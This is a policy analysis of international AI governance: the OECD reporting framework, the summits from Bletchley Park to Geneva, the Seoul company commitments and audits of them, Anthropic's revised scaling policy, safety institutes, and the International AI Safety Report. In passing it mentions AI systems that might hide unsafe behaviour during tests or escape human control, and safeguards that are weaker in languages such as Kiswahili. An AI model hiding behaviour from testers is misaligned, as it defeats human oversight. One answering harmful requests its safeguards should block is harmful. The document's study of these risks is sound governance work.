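It was also unclear who the reports were for. Ema and colleagues interviewed staff at 11 of the first 19 filers, seven of them Japanese and four American, and found five intended audiences: international bodies, policymakers, business customers, the general public and the company's own employees. One document rarely works well for both a hospital choosing a supplier, which needs test results and known limitations, and a general reader, who needs a plain explanation. In the Brookings survey, about half the respondents knew of the framework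 but not in detail. The survey recruited people through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so awareness in the wider industry is probably lower.

The reports were also hard to verify. Most organisations did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. Many described red-teaming and safety evaluations, but few gave error rates or benchmark scores that would show whether these worked. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questionnaire, because many questions took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer truthfully without describing how it does X.

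The best argument for the framework is that preparing a report can improve coordination inside a company. Many of the people Ema and colleagues interviewed said the questions made departments talk to each other and build a shared understanding of who was responsible for what. Companies could get this benefit even if nobody read their reports. However, the evidence for it comes from people who had chosen to take part, and neither study measured whether any AI system became safer.

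### What version 2.0 changed

Version 2.0 deals best with comparability. Model developers, application developers and deployers now get questions that fit their role, so a transport company that only buys models no longer has to explain how they are trained. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, several questions combine tick-boxes with written answers. Readers can therefore count how many organisations report a practice and then read how they carry it out. A tick still reveals little about quality, because an organisation could tick the same box after two days of red-teaming or three months of it.

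Readers can search the published reports by keyword, country and reporting period. Bogen and colleagues had also wanted filters for an organisation's role and size, which would let a small deployer find reports from similar organisations.

The new form is simpler for small businesses, and 15 of the 31 filers in 2026 were new to the framework. The form's effect is difficult to separate from that of the French campaign, since eight or nine of the newcomers were French. Nine of the 25 organisations from the first round had not filed again by the end of November.

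It is still mostly unclear who the reports are for. Asking about an organisation's role establishes who is writing the report, but not who is meant to read it. Ema and colleagues had proposed that each report state its intended readers at the top, but the OECD does not list this among the changes.

Verification has not improved. Bogen and colleagues recommended that filers disclose which parts of a report an independent auditor had checked, when, and with what findings. The OECD still warns that it "does not review, screen, verify, or redact" what organisations submit. One argument against adding checks is that a company that fears a bad grade can stop filing, and several filers objected strongly when Ema and colleagues showed them a sample ranking of reports. But without any check, a careless company can write much the same report as a careful one, which gives the careful company less reason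 to take part. Publishing the audits that companies already commission seems a reasonable compromise, because it would add evidence without ranking companies.

Binding law may help make companies' answers more reliable. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) compared version 2.0 with the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models. The OECD's *Bridging frameworks* reports that 80% of the questions concern matters the EU rules also cover, and that 58% of those align strongly or partly, or a little under half of the whole questionnaire. A company that must satisfy a European regulator on the same point has a better reason to answer accurately. It can also reuse the evidence, which makes filing easier, but the report may then contain less new information.

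Eligibility to file reports has not kept pace with the growth of the Friends Group. Bogen and colleagues found 13 member countries whose organisations could not file, and recommended opening the framework to all of them. They were unsure about three, Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus, because the EU's own adherence might be enough. By the same test, the number had risen to 21 by August 2026, as countries such as Kazakhstan, Morocco, the Philippines and Rwanda joined the group. Thai companies also cannot file, although Thailand's foreign ministry helps to lead the group's workshops on the reporting framework.

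## The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The Hiroshima process began among the G7 governments, and China had no part in it. Later in 2023 the British government invited the EU and 27 countries, including China, to discuss the dangers of frontier AI at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed.

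| Summit | Host | Main text | Countries on the official list | Of these, outside the OECD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom | Bletchley Declaration | 28, plus the EU | 12 |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Korea and the United Kingdom | Seoul Declaration | 10, plus the EU | 1 |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet | 58, plus the EU and the African Union Commission | 27 |
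| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 90, plus the EU and a UN agency | 53 |

China is on every list except Seoul's. The United States and the United Kingdom are on every list except that of Paris.

### Bletchley Park, November 2023

The British government chose the summit's guests and subject. In a press release, the UK government (2023) called the participants "leading AI nations", but the term was loose, since they included Kenya, Rwanda and the Philippines. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the purpose was to identify next steps for developing frontier AI safely.

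The UK government published the full text and the list of countries as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). In it, governments warn that frontier AI could do severe harm if people misuse it on purpose or if developers lose control of a system that does not follow human intentions. The governments were most worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

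The Bletchley Declaration set a modest agenda that did not require any country to pass laws or test models. Governments agreed to build a shared scientific understanding of AI's risks and to develop national policies that reflect them, though these policies could differ "based on national circumstances". The declaration also gave developers of frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans.

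The declaration is still important because of who accepted it. The United States and China both accepted a text that treats catastrophic harm from AI as a real possibility, as did Brazil, India, Nigeria and Saudi Arabia. Most people now call these countries signatories, although the document has no signatures and ends with a list of the countries represented. New Zealand was not represented at the summit but joined the declaration in October 2024.

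Bletchley also led to the Safety Report and the first safety institute, and both have probably had more practical effect than the declaration.

### Seoul, May 2024

Korea and the United Kingdom co-hosted the second summit, which was held at two levels. On 21 May, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak led a video meeting of leaders. The UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024) lists the participants as the seven G7 countries, the EU, Australia, Korea and Singapore. The leaders' session was therefore little more than an enlarged G7, without China, India or any country from Africa or Latin America.

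The ministers' session the next day included a wider group. The Philippine News Agency's *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI* reported that representatives came from 19 countries, the UN and the European Commission. Executives from OpenAI and Google DeepMind also attended. The ministers adopted a joint statement in line with the leaders' declaration.

The summits' focus had already begun to widen beyond safety at Seoul in 2024. *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), published by the Australian government, makes safety one of three aims, alongside innovation and inclusivity. In it, the leaders also welcomed UN talks on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that the General Assembly adopted that September. They addressed the science of safety in a separate Statement of Intent, which built on a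 Bletchley session about testing models. Companies made the summit's most specific safety promises.

### Paris, February 2025

France called its meeting the AI Action Summit and invited India to co-chair it. Participants from more than 100 countries included governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. The summit produced a statement with six priorities, including making AI more accessible, avoiding market concentration, protecting the environment and improving the future of work. A footnote limits the statement to civilian uses of AI, as at earlier summits.

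Some of the priorities came with projects. Nine countries, among them France, Germany, India, Kenya and Nigeria, launched a platform and incubator for "public interest AI" to support shared data, open models and training. Other plans included an observatory on AI's energy use with the International Energy Agency and a network of centres to study AI's effect on jobs. These initiatives are more concrete than anything in the Bletchley Declaration, but they have little to do with its subject.

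The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), from the French president's office, lists 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission. The Prime Minister of Canada's website (2025) has the same list. Both versions date from 11 February. The Élysée expected more countries to add their names afterwards, which probably explains reports of more than 60.

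Six countries from the Bletchley list were missing: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, the United Kingdom and the United States. The last two drew the most attention because the United Kingdom had started the summit series and the United States is home to most of the leading developers.

The American government gave no immediate reason for not signing the statement, as Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported on the day. The best evidence is Vice President JD Vance's speech to the summit, in which he warned against regulating AI too heavily. The statement did not regulate anything, but a government with this outlook might still dislike parts of it. According to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025), the signatories called for stronger AI governance through a "global dialogue" and urged against "market concentration".

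Explaining Britain's decision, a spokesperson for Prime Minister Keir Starmer told reporters that the country would "only ever sign up to initiatives that are in the UK's national interest". The government also complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. Britain was therefore objecting partly to too little governance, whereas the United States had apparently objected to too much. A year later the United Kingdom endorsed the New Delhi text, which has even less on both subjects. This makes it harder to believe that the stated objections were the whole reason, and a wish to stay close to Washington may have played a part.

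Either government would have found it hard to reopen the text once the summit had begun. The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) records that EU member states approved the statement on 6 February, four days before the opening.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India called the fourth meeting the AI Impact Summit. It was the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). It was also by far the largest. About 118 countries took part, according to The Pioneer's *81 nations back New Delhi Declaration on AI* (2026).

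The declaration has seven themes, which India called *chakras*: skills, access to AI for social empowerment, trustworthiness, energy efficiency, science, wider access to AI resources, and economic growth. Most themes come with a voluntary initiative. The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, for example, is meant to help countries obtain basic AI resources. The Trusted AI Commons collects tools, benchmarks and good practice that anyone can adapt, and a network links scientific institutions that use AI.

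Newspapers gave several different totals for the countries that endorsed the declaration. The official list from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD), a UN agency that finances farming in poor areas. The lower figures come from different dates and different ways of counting:

| Stage | Countries | With the EU and IFAD |
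|---|---|---|
| By 21 February 2026 | 86 | 88 |
| After Bangladesh joined | 87 | 89 |
| After Costa Rica and Guatemala joined | 89 | 91 |
| Official list, with Colombia | 90 | 92 |

Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026) counted only countries, while News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) also counted the two organisations, for a total of 88. The list in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) dates from the second stage. The figure of 91 comes from the Indian electronics ministry, as reported in Eastern Mirror's *The number of countries and international organisations joining the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026) gives the same count without IFAD,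 as "89 countries and the EU". Colombia must have joined last, because it is the only country on the final list that is neither on the embassy's list nor among the late arrivals that the ministry named.

India may have expected the trouble. A draft in the Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) has a placeholder in the preamble for the number of countries, but the final text gives no number there.

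The 90 countries include the United States, the United Kingdom and China, as well as Russia and Ukraine, and Israel and Iran. Texts that so many governments agree on usually require very little of them, and this declaration requires almost nothing. A country could endorse it and ignore every initiative in it without breaking a commitment. The word "voluntary" appears ten times, and governments only "take note" of six of the initiatives, which in diplomatic language means acknowledging that they exist without supporting them or promising to join.

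Weak legal force does not fully explain the American endorsement, because the Paris statement was not binding either. The contents had also changed. The Paris statement referred to human rights, gender equality, market concentration and the UN's planned panel and dialogue on AI. The New Delhi text omits all of these and instead includes "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies "that enable innovation", both of which fit Vance's argument in Paris. China had already accepted the Paris statement and probably needed less persuading, but the New Delhi text also includes a promise to respect "national sovereignty", which Chinese diplomats regularly ask for.

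### How the wording changed

Word counts give a rough idea of how far the subject moved. "Risk" occurs 18 times in the Bletchley Declaration, including in "risk-based", once in the Paris statement and never in the New Delhi declaration. The corresponding counts for "safety" are 12, 4 and 0.

At Bletchley, governments wrote about severe risks, including catastrophic harm and loss of control. In Paris, they praised the first two summits for their work on safety, but the only risks they promised to address were those to "information integrity", which mainly means disinformation. The passage from New Delhi that comes closest to severe risk acknowledges that understanding "potential security aspects" remains important, without specifying those aspects.

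On testing, the Bletchley text includes safety tests by developers, evaluation metrics, and governments' own ability to examine models. In Seoul, leaders issued a separate statement on the subject. The Paris statement does not mention testing models for dangerous abilities, and "audit" appears only in a list of areas where the public interest platform might help. In New Delhi, the Trusted AI Commons includes benchmarks among its resources, which countries may use voluntarily.

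*Development*, by contrast, became more prominent. At Bletchley, governments supported policies to help poorer countries build AI capacity and close the "development gap", but gave them only one paragraph near the middle of the declaration. Seoul's leaders put "inclusive" in the title of theirs. In Paris, reducing digital divides was the first of six priorities, and nearly every section of the New Delhi declaration was about development.

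The largest addition concerns access. Governments at Bletchley did not discuss who should be able to use advanced models or the computers that run them. The Paris summit added open models and the idea of AI as a public good. The first theme in the body of the New Delhi text is "democratizing AI resources". Governments there recognised the importance of making these resources affordable for all countries, but set no targets for prices, funding or computing time.

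Digital Watch's *Geneva 2027 Summit and Switzerland's vision for AI* summarises the summits' themes as existential risk at Bletchley, innovation and security in Seoul, economic and social impact in Paris, and development and inclusion in New Delhi. This summary is broadly right, but "existential risk" is too strong for Bletchley. Governments there wrote about catastrophic harm, which need not threaten humanity's survival.

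### How the series runs without an organisation

The Bletchley series has no charter, permanent secretariat or shared budget, and no treaty or resolution set it up. No rule requires another summit, so the series continues because a government offers to host and the others are willing to come.

The next host is usually named at or before the previous summit. The British government announced the next hosts at Bletchley, and leaders in Seoul looked ahead to the meeting in France. India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted its own a year later. In June 2025, the Swiss government said it wanted to host the 2027 summit and told two departments to start preparing with India, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Switzerland to host a global summit on artificial intelligence in 2027* (2025). In January 2026, it confirmed that it had the money but left the final decision to the New Delhi summit,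 according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). In New Delhi, President Guy Parmelin then announced that Geneva would be the venue. The United Arab Emirates is due to host in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026).

The host pays for the summit, sends the invitations, chooses the theme and prepares the text for negotiation. Other governments can ask for changes or refuse to endorse the result, but they have no standing committee to keep a subject on the agenda. The official title could therefore change from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact" in under three years without any vote to change the purpose. Co-hosts provide some continuity. Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit after Bletchley Park, and India co-hosted the Paris summit before holding its own.

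The same arrangement makes it hard to follow up on promises. An OECD committee has to report on how governments carry out the AI Principles, but no official body has to do this for the Bletchley Declaration, in which countries resolved in 2023 to build risk-based policies.

The summit format also has advantages. The British government could bring the United States and China together within months because it did not have to negotiate a founding agreement or decide who qualified as a member. A host can also react quickly to new developments. Because there is no membership to give up, a country that refuses one summit's text can return at the next, as the United States and the United Kingdom did.

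### Whether the series lost its purpose

The last two summits are a disappointment for anyone who saw the series as the place where governments would deal with the most dangerous AI systems. The series started because frontier AI might cause catastrophes that cross borders. Models have become much more capable since then, but the official texts have moved away from catastrophic risk. UN bodies already work on development and skills, whereas few other meetings had brought American and Chinese ministers together to discuss losing control of AI.

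The counterargument is that a summit of 28 countries had no right to set priorities for the rest. In a speech, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that power over AI "sits in the hands of a few" and that most developing nations are "left out in the cold". Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of non-OECD countries on the official list rose from 12 to 53, and the number of African countries rose from three to 12. For many of these governments, lack of access to AI is a more immediate problem than a model that escapes human control, and a summit series that ignored this would have struggled to keep them interested.

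It is doubtful that the summits had to give up strong wording on risk to gain a wider membership. The Bletchley group was already fairly mixed, and it accepted such wording alongside a paragraph on development. Of the 28 countries that warned of catastrophic harm there in 2023, all but Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the 2026 New Delhi declaration, which does not contain the word "risk". New members therefore cannot be the only cause of the change. The change of government in Washington and each host's freedom to choose its theme seem at least as important.

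The newcomers also gained less than the list suggests. They obtained a text about their own concerns, but no money, chips or guaranteed access to models. A country may also have endorsed the text without helping to write it. EU governments saw a revised draft before the New Delhi summit, but it is unclear how much smaller delegations influenced the wording. About a quarter of the countries that took part did not endorse the declaration.

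The summits also produced a scientific report and a network of safety institutes, and a fairer assessment would consider these alongside the declarations. The report and the network continued after governments had largely stopped writing about safety in their joint texts.

### Geneva, June 2027

The fifth summit will take place on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, a conference centre in Geneva. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and progress for all, and to encourage its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The official description therefore mentions safety again, although "safe use" is a broader and milder subject than the safe development of frontier AI, which the British had chosen.

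Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is coordinating the summit. In the months before it, governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups can take part in a series of consultations and events called Road to Geneva. If the organisers use what they hear, outsiders can influence the agenda earlier than they could at a two-day meeting.

The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) estimates that the main event will cost about 6 million Swiss francs. Sponsors may contribute, but the government has ruled out letting them influence the agenda or the political results. This rule is useful because the companies under discussion are also prominent guests at the summits. Albert Rösti, the minister whose department leads the preparations, expects the summit to succeed despite a budget that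 Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026) describes as rather small.

When Rösti announced the dates in July 2026, he said Switzerland wants developing countries to have a part in AI. Switzerland also hopes to connect rule-making more closely with science and practical uses (La Télé, *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève*, 2026). Swiss officials told the Indian news site ThePrint that the summit would draw attention to international law and fundamental rights (*Geneva selected to host the 2027 AI summit to protect fundamental rights*, 2026). Given what happened in Paris, the American response will be worth watching if rights return to the final text.

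Reports differ on the United Nations' role in the summit. *Switzerland to Host 2027 World AI Summit in Geneva* (2026), from the Indian news agency ANI, described the event as co-hosted with UN partners and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology. The official Swiss plans do not support this. They name the environment and communications department as the lead, working with the foreign and economic departments, and do not mention the ITU as a host.

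The confusion probably comes from AI for Good, the ITU's yearly conference, where Rösti spoke about the summit on the day of ANI's report. The Social Science Research Council's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* lists only two Swiss departments as organisers and places the summit "alongside" AI for Good. Slides in the ITU's *Side event AI4Good Global Summit* (2026) appear to show the two events side by side at Palexpo in 2027. Delegates from countries with small budgets could attend both on one trip, but the Swiss government will still control its summit's invitations and agenda.

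## The company commitments, safety institutes and scientific report that came out of the summits

Although each host chose a new theme, some of the work begun at Bletchley and Seoul continued between the summits. Companies promised to set limits on the risks they would accept, and governments founded institutes to test advanced models. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of machine learning, began leading a regular report on what scientists know about AI's dangers. No treaty requires any of this, so companies can rewrite their promises, and governments can close an institute or stop paying for a report.

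### What the companies promised in Seoul

On 21 May 2024 the British and Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents. Each company had to publish a safety framework, a document on how it handles severe risks, by the Paris summit in February 2025. The main promises are these:

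1. Assess a model's risks throughout its life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and monitor how close each model comes to them.
3. Explain which safeguards will keep the risks below the thresholds, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting its weights from theft.
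4. Decide in advance what to do if a model reaches a threshold. If no safeguards can bring the risk back down, the company commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

Suppose a developer sets its threshold at the point where a model gives a chemistry student real help in making a nerve agent, and a new model reaches it. The developer could add filters that block such requests and test whether people can get round them. If people can, and nothing else works, the developer has to keep the model off the market. If thieves could also steal the model and remove the filters, the developer may have to stop developing it.

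This commitment is more demanding than anything governments accepted in the summit declarations, but the companies have a lot of freedom in how they apply it. Each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government, and no outside body approves them or decides whether a model has crossed one. The companies must explain their choices and publish how they are carrying out the commitments, though they can keep sensitive commercial details from the public.

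The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, pointed out that the original list included most of the leading Western developers but only one Chinese frontier company, the start-up Zhipu. According to the news service MLex (2025), the British government added four names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit: Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. These additions brought the total to 20, but Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of China's most important developers, did not sign.

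### Whether the companies kept their promises

The promise to publish a framework is the easiest to check. Twelve of the 20 companies had published one by the time of the most detailed audit, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The table shows each framework's score.

| Home of the company | Published a framework (audit score) | Had not published one |
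|---|---|---|
| United States | Anthropic (34%), OpenAI (33%), Meta (21%), Google DeepMind (20%), Amazon (18%), Microsoft (18%), Nvidia (16%), xAI (16%), Magic (11%) | Inflection AI |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 (24%) | Technology Innovation Institute |
| Korea | Naver (10%) | – |
| Canada | Cohere (8%) | – |
| China | – | Zhipu, MiniMax, 01.AI |
| France | – | Mistral AI |

The table leaves out Samsung and IBM, which are in neither of the audit's groups. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by an organisation that evaluates AI models, notes that IBM had summarised its existing practices.

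None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, so the apparent agreement between Western and Chinese developers had little substance. Mistral's failure to publish one is also awkward, because its home country, France, hosted the summit that served as the deadline.

For the audit, researchers at the organisation SaferAI scored each of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria, from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary description. The criteria cover how a company identifies risks, how it analyses them, how it reduces them and who makes the decisions, and each area counts for a quarter of the total. Two researchers did the initial scoring and two more reviewed it. The median score was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

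Anthropic's score of 34% measures how well its written framework meets criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, not how many of its Seoul promises it kept. Those industries have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues call the criteria aspirational. They judged only what the companies had written, so a careful company with a short document could score lower than a careless one with a long document. SaferAI had helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

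Even so, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, the point that mattered most in Seoul. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Such thresholds hardly restrict a company, because its managers can decide after the tests whether the model has reached them. Companies also often wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, and usually left unclear who could make the final decision.

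xAI is a good example. Its draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous abilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which Stelling and colleagues say exceeded the draft's thresholds in cybersecurity tests. The final version of the framework came out in August without those thresholds.

Other reviews reached similar conclusions. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, found just after the Paris deadline that most of the original 16 signatories had not kept every part of the promise. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which covers more than the frameworks, had seven outside experts grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no full framework.

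Anthropic received the best grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights, whose customers can add their own safety controls. This may be a fair complaint about the grade, but it does not excuse Mistral's failure to publish the framework it had promised.

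### Anthropic and the promise to stop

Companies can easily keep the promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model while no model is close to a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic decided it could no longer make a promise of this kind that held regardless of what its competitors did.

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023, before the Seoul summit. Anthropic described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) divided the earlier commitments into two groups. Anthropic will carry out some measures whatever its competitors do, such as keeping its existing protections against the misuse of models for chemical and biological weapons. The more demanding measures, including security strong enough to stop theft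 by most governments, are now recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

Anthropic argues that the danger to the world depends on every developer. It says that if a careful company paused while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

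Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. One is when Anthropic has a clear lead. The other is when all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that Anthropic has yet to match. Neither applies in a close race where even one competitor lacks strong safety measures. This is a large gap, because a promise to stop would probably matter most in such a race.

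On a plain reading, the new policy conflicts with the Seoul commitments, because the promise not to develop or deploy has no exception for a company with reckless competitors. But the signatories also agreed that their approaches "may evolve" as long as they publish the changes and their reasons, which Anthropic did. They can also base thresholds on "other relevant risk factors", and a company might argue that these include the models its competitors have already released. Anthropic probably stayed within the letter of the commitments, but only because signatories can weaken their most important promise if they explain why.

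The earlier pledge was also weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research centre GovAI, identifies an escape clause in the old versions. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, five months after Seoul, Anthropic widened it to cover any competitor that was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, accepts in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause.

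Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably. They think an honest policy is better than a promise the company would not keep, and they value the new reports, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic has to assess the overall risk from its models. Their main worry is that other companies will use the change as an excuse. By June 2026 OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic may have influenced them, but it was not the only cause, since the SaferAI audit had already found companies weakening their frameworks before version 3.0 came out.

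Anthropic still held back a model after dropping the promise. In April 2026 it added a sentence to the policy to make clear that it was free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). On 30 November it delayed training its next model, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that the company could extend the six-week delay in January if its progress on safety and security is not good enough.

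This is more than most developers have done, but a voluntary delay gives outsiders less assurance than a commitment because they cannot know in advance what would trigger the next delay or how long it would last. Anthropic's chief executive seems to agree that voluntary steps are not enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a general pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposes a law that would set speed limits for all frontier developers.

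### The safety institutes and their network

Britain and the United States each set up a safety institute at the time of the Bletchley summit. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak argued that AI companies should not "mark their own homework", so governments needed staff who could test models themselves. In Seoul, ten countries and the EU agreed to connect such institutes in a network.

The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with the ten members listed in the table. Germany and Italy had supported the plan in Seoul but were not members, and neither was China. Kenya was a member, although it had not been at the leaders' session.

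| Member | Institute | Year it started | Size or budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | 2023 | Grew out of a taskforce with £100 million |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | 2023 | $10 million allocated in March 2024 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | About 23 staff |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute | 2024 (as a research centre, 2022) | S$10 million a year |
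| European Union | AI Office | 2024 | Part of the European Commission |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | C$50 million over five years |
| Korea | AI Safety Institute | 2024 | Plans for at least 30 staff |
| France | National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security | 2025 | – |
| Australia | AI Safety Institute | Announced in November 2025 | A$29.9 million over four years |
| Kenya | No details announced | – | – |

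The institutes' budgets are small compared with those of the companies whose models they test. Budgets also vary widely between institutes, so the network depends heavily on Britain, which has coordinated it since December 2025. India announced an institute in January 2025, with universities and companies as partners, but was not a founding member of the network.

The members have run joint tests mainly to check whether institutes in different countries can measure the same thing in the same way. For the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tried shared tests on a version of Meta's Llama model. A later exercise covered ten languages, including French, Telugu and Kiswahili, and found that models' safeguards were often slightly weaker outside English. That finding is useful for a country such as Kenya, where a chatbot that refuses a harmful request in English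 might answer it in Kiswahili.

In July 2025 the network turned to AI agents and tested ways to evaluate whether they leak sensitive information or help with cyberattacks. Agents are harder to test than chatbots because a small change in the setup can change the result. The exercises have therefore done more to improve testing methods than to judge particular models, and no company has to pass a network test before releasing a model.

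### New names for the institutes

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Observers took this as a sign that it would focus on threats such as cyberattacks and weapons, and leave out problems such as biased algorithms.

The American institute changed more. In June 2025 it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. It would still evaluate models, but it would also represent American interests abroad and resist foreign rules that the government considered burdensome. It took its present name, which includes the words "Super Intelligence", in October 2026.

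The network then changed its name too, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The new name fits the joint exercises quite well and is probably easier for the US government to accept. It also makes the network's purpose less clear, since people can measure a model to make it safer or just to show how good it is.

### How the institutes get access to models

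An institute can download an open model and test it without asking anyone. For a closed model, it needs the developer's help, especially if it wants to run tests before release or with some safeguards turned off.

At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but by late April 2024 three of them had not given the British institute that access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, which cites Politico. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said many companies were waiting for Britain and the United States to agree on common procedures.

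Access improved in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the American institute that covered major new models before and after release. The British and American institutes then jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their public release. Companies can also benefit from this testing, because government experts may know more than company staff about weapons or cyberattacks.

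Both institutes have relied on such voluntary arrangements. A developer can refuse testing, allow only a few days for it, or release the model whatever the testers find. Institutes that depend on developers' goodwill may also hesitate to publish harsh results, though this is hard to prove from outside.

The EU's AI Office has much stronger powers than its partners in the network because it is also a regulator. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents from providers of general-purpose models on the European market, evaluate the models and require changes. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. However, the office's role as a regulator may make companies more guarded in what they tell it.

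Some companies and experts now want outside testing that does not depend on the institutes alone. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) reports that participants in a discussion of that summer's meetings generally wanted a wider group of independent evaluators. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators who have access similar to its employees'. Amodei wants a law to require this of frontier developers, and notes that the White House has recommended similar steps in an accord on superintelligence. Evaluators inside a company can see models that it never releases, which tests shortly before launch would miss.

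### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley commissioned the Safety Report so that they could debate policy using the same evidence. Ministers in Seoul agreed to support further editions. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* describes the aim as a "shared science-based understanding" of frontier AI's risks that keeps up with the technology.

The British government chose Bengio as chair and provides the staff who organise the work. Bengio and the lead writers bring in researchers from universities, companies and other organisations. The participating governments, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominate a member of an advisory panel. The panel comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes into the report. A government can therefore object to a finding but, unlike with a summit declaration, cannot veto it.

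The first full edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by 96 experts and published on 29 January 2025, groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. Malicious use includes scams, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliable advice to the possibility that future systems will hide unsafe behaviour during tests. The wider effects include job losses, energy use and dependence on a few providers, so the report has always covered more than catastrophic risk.

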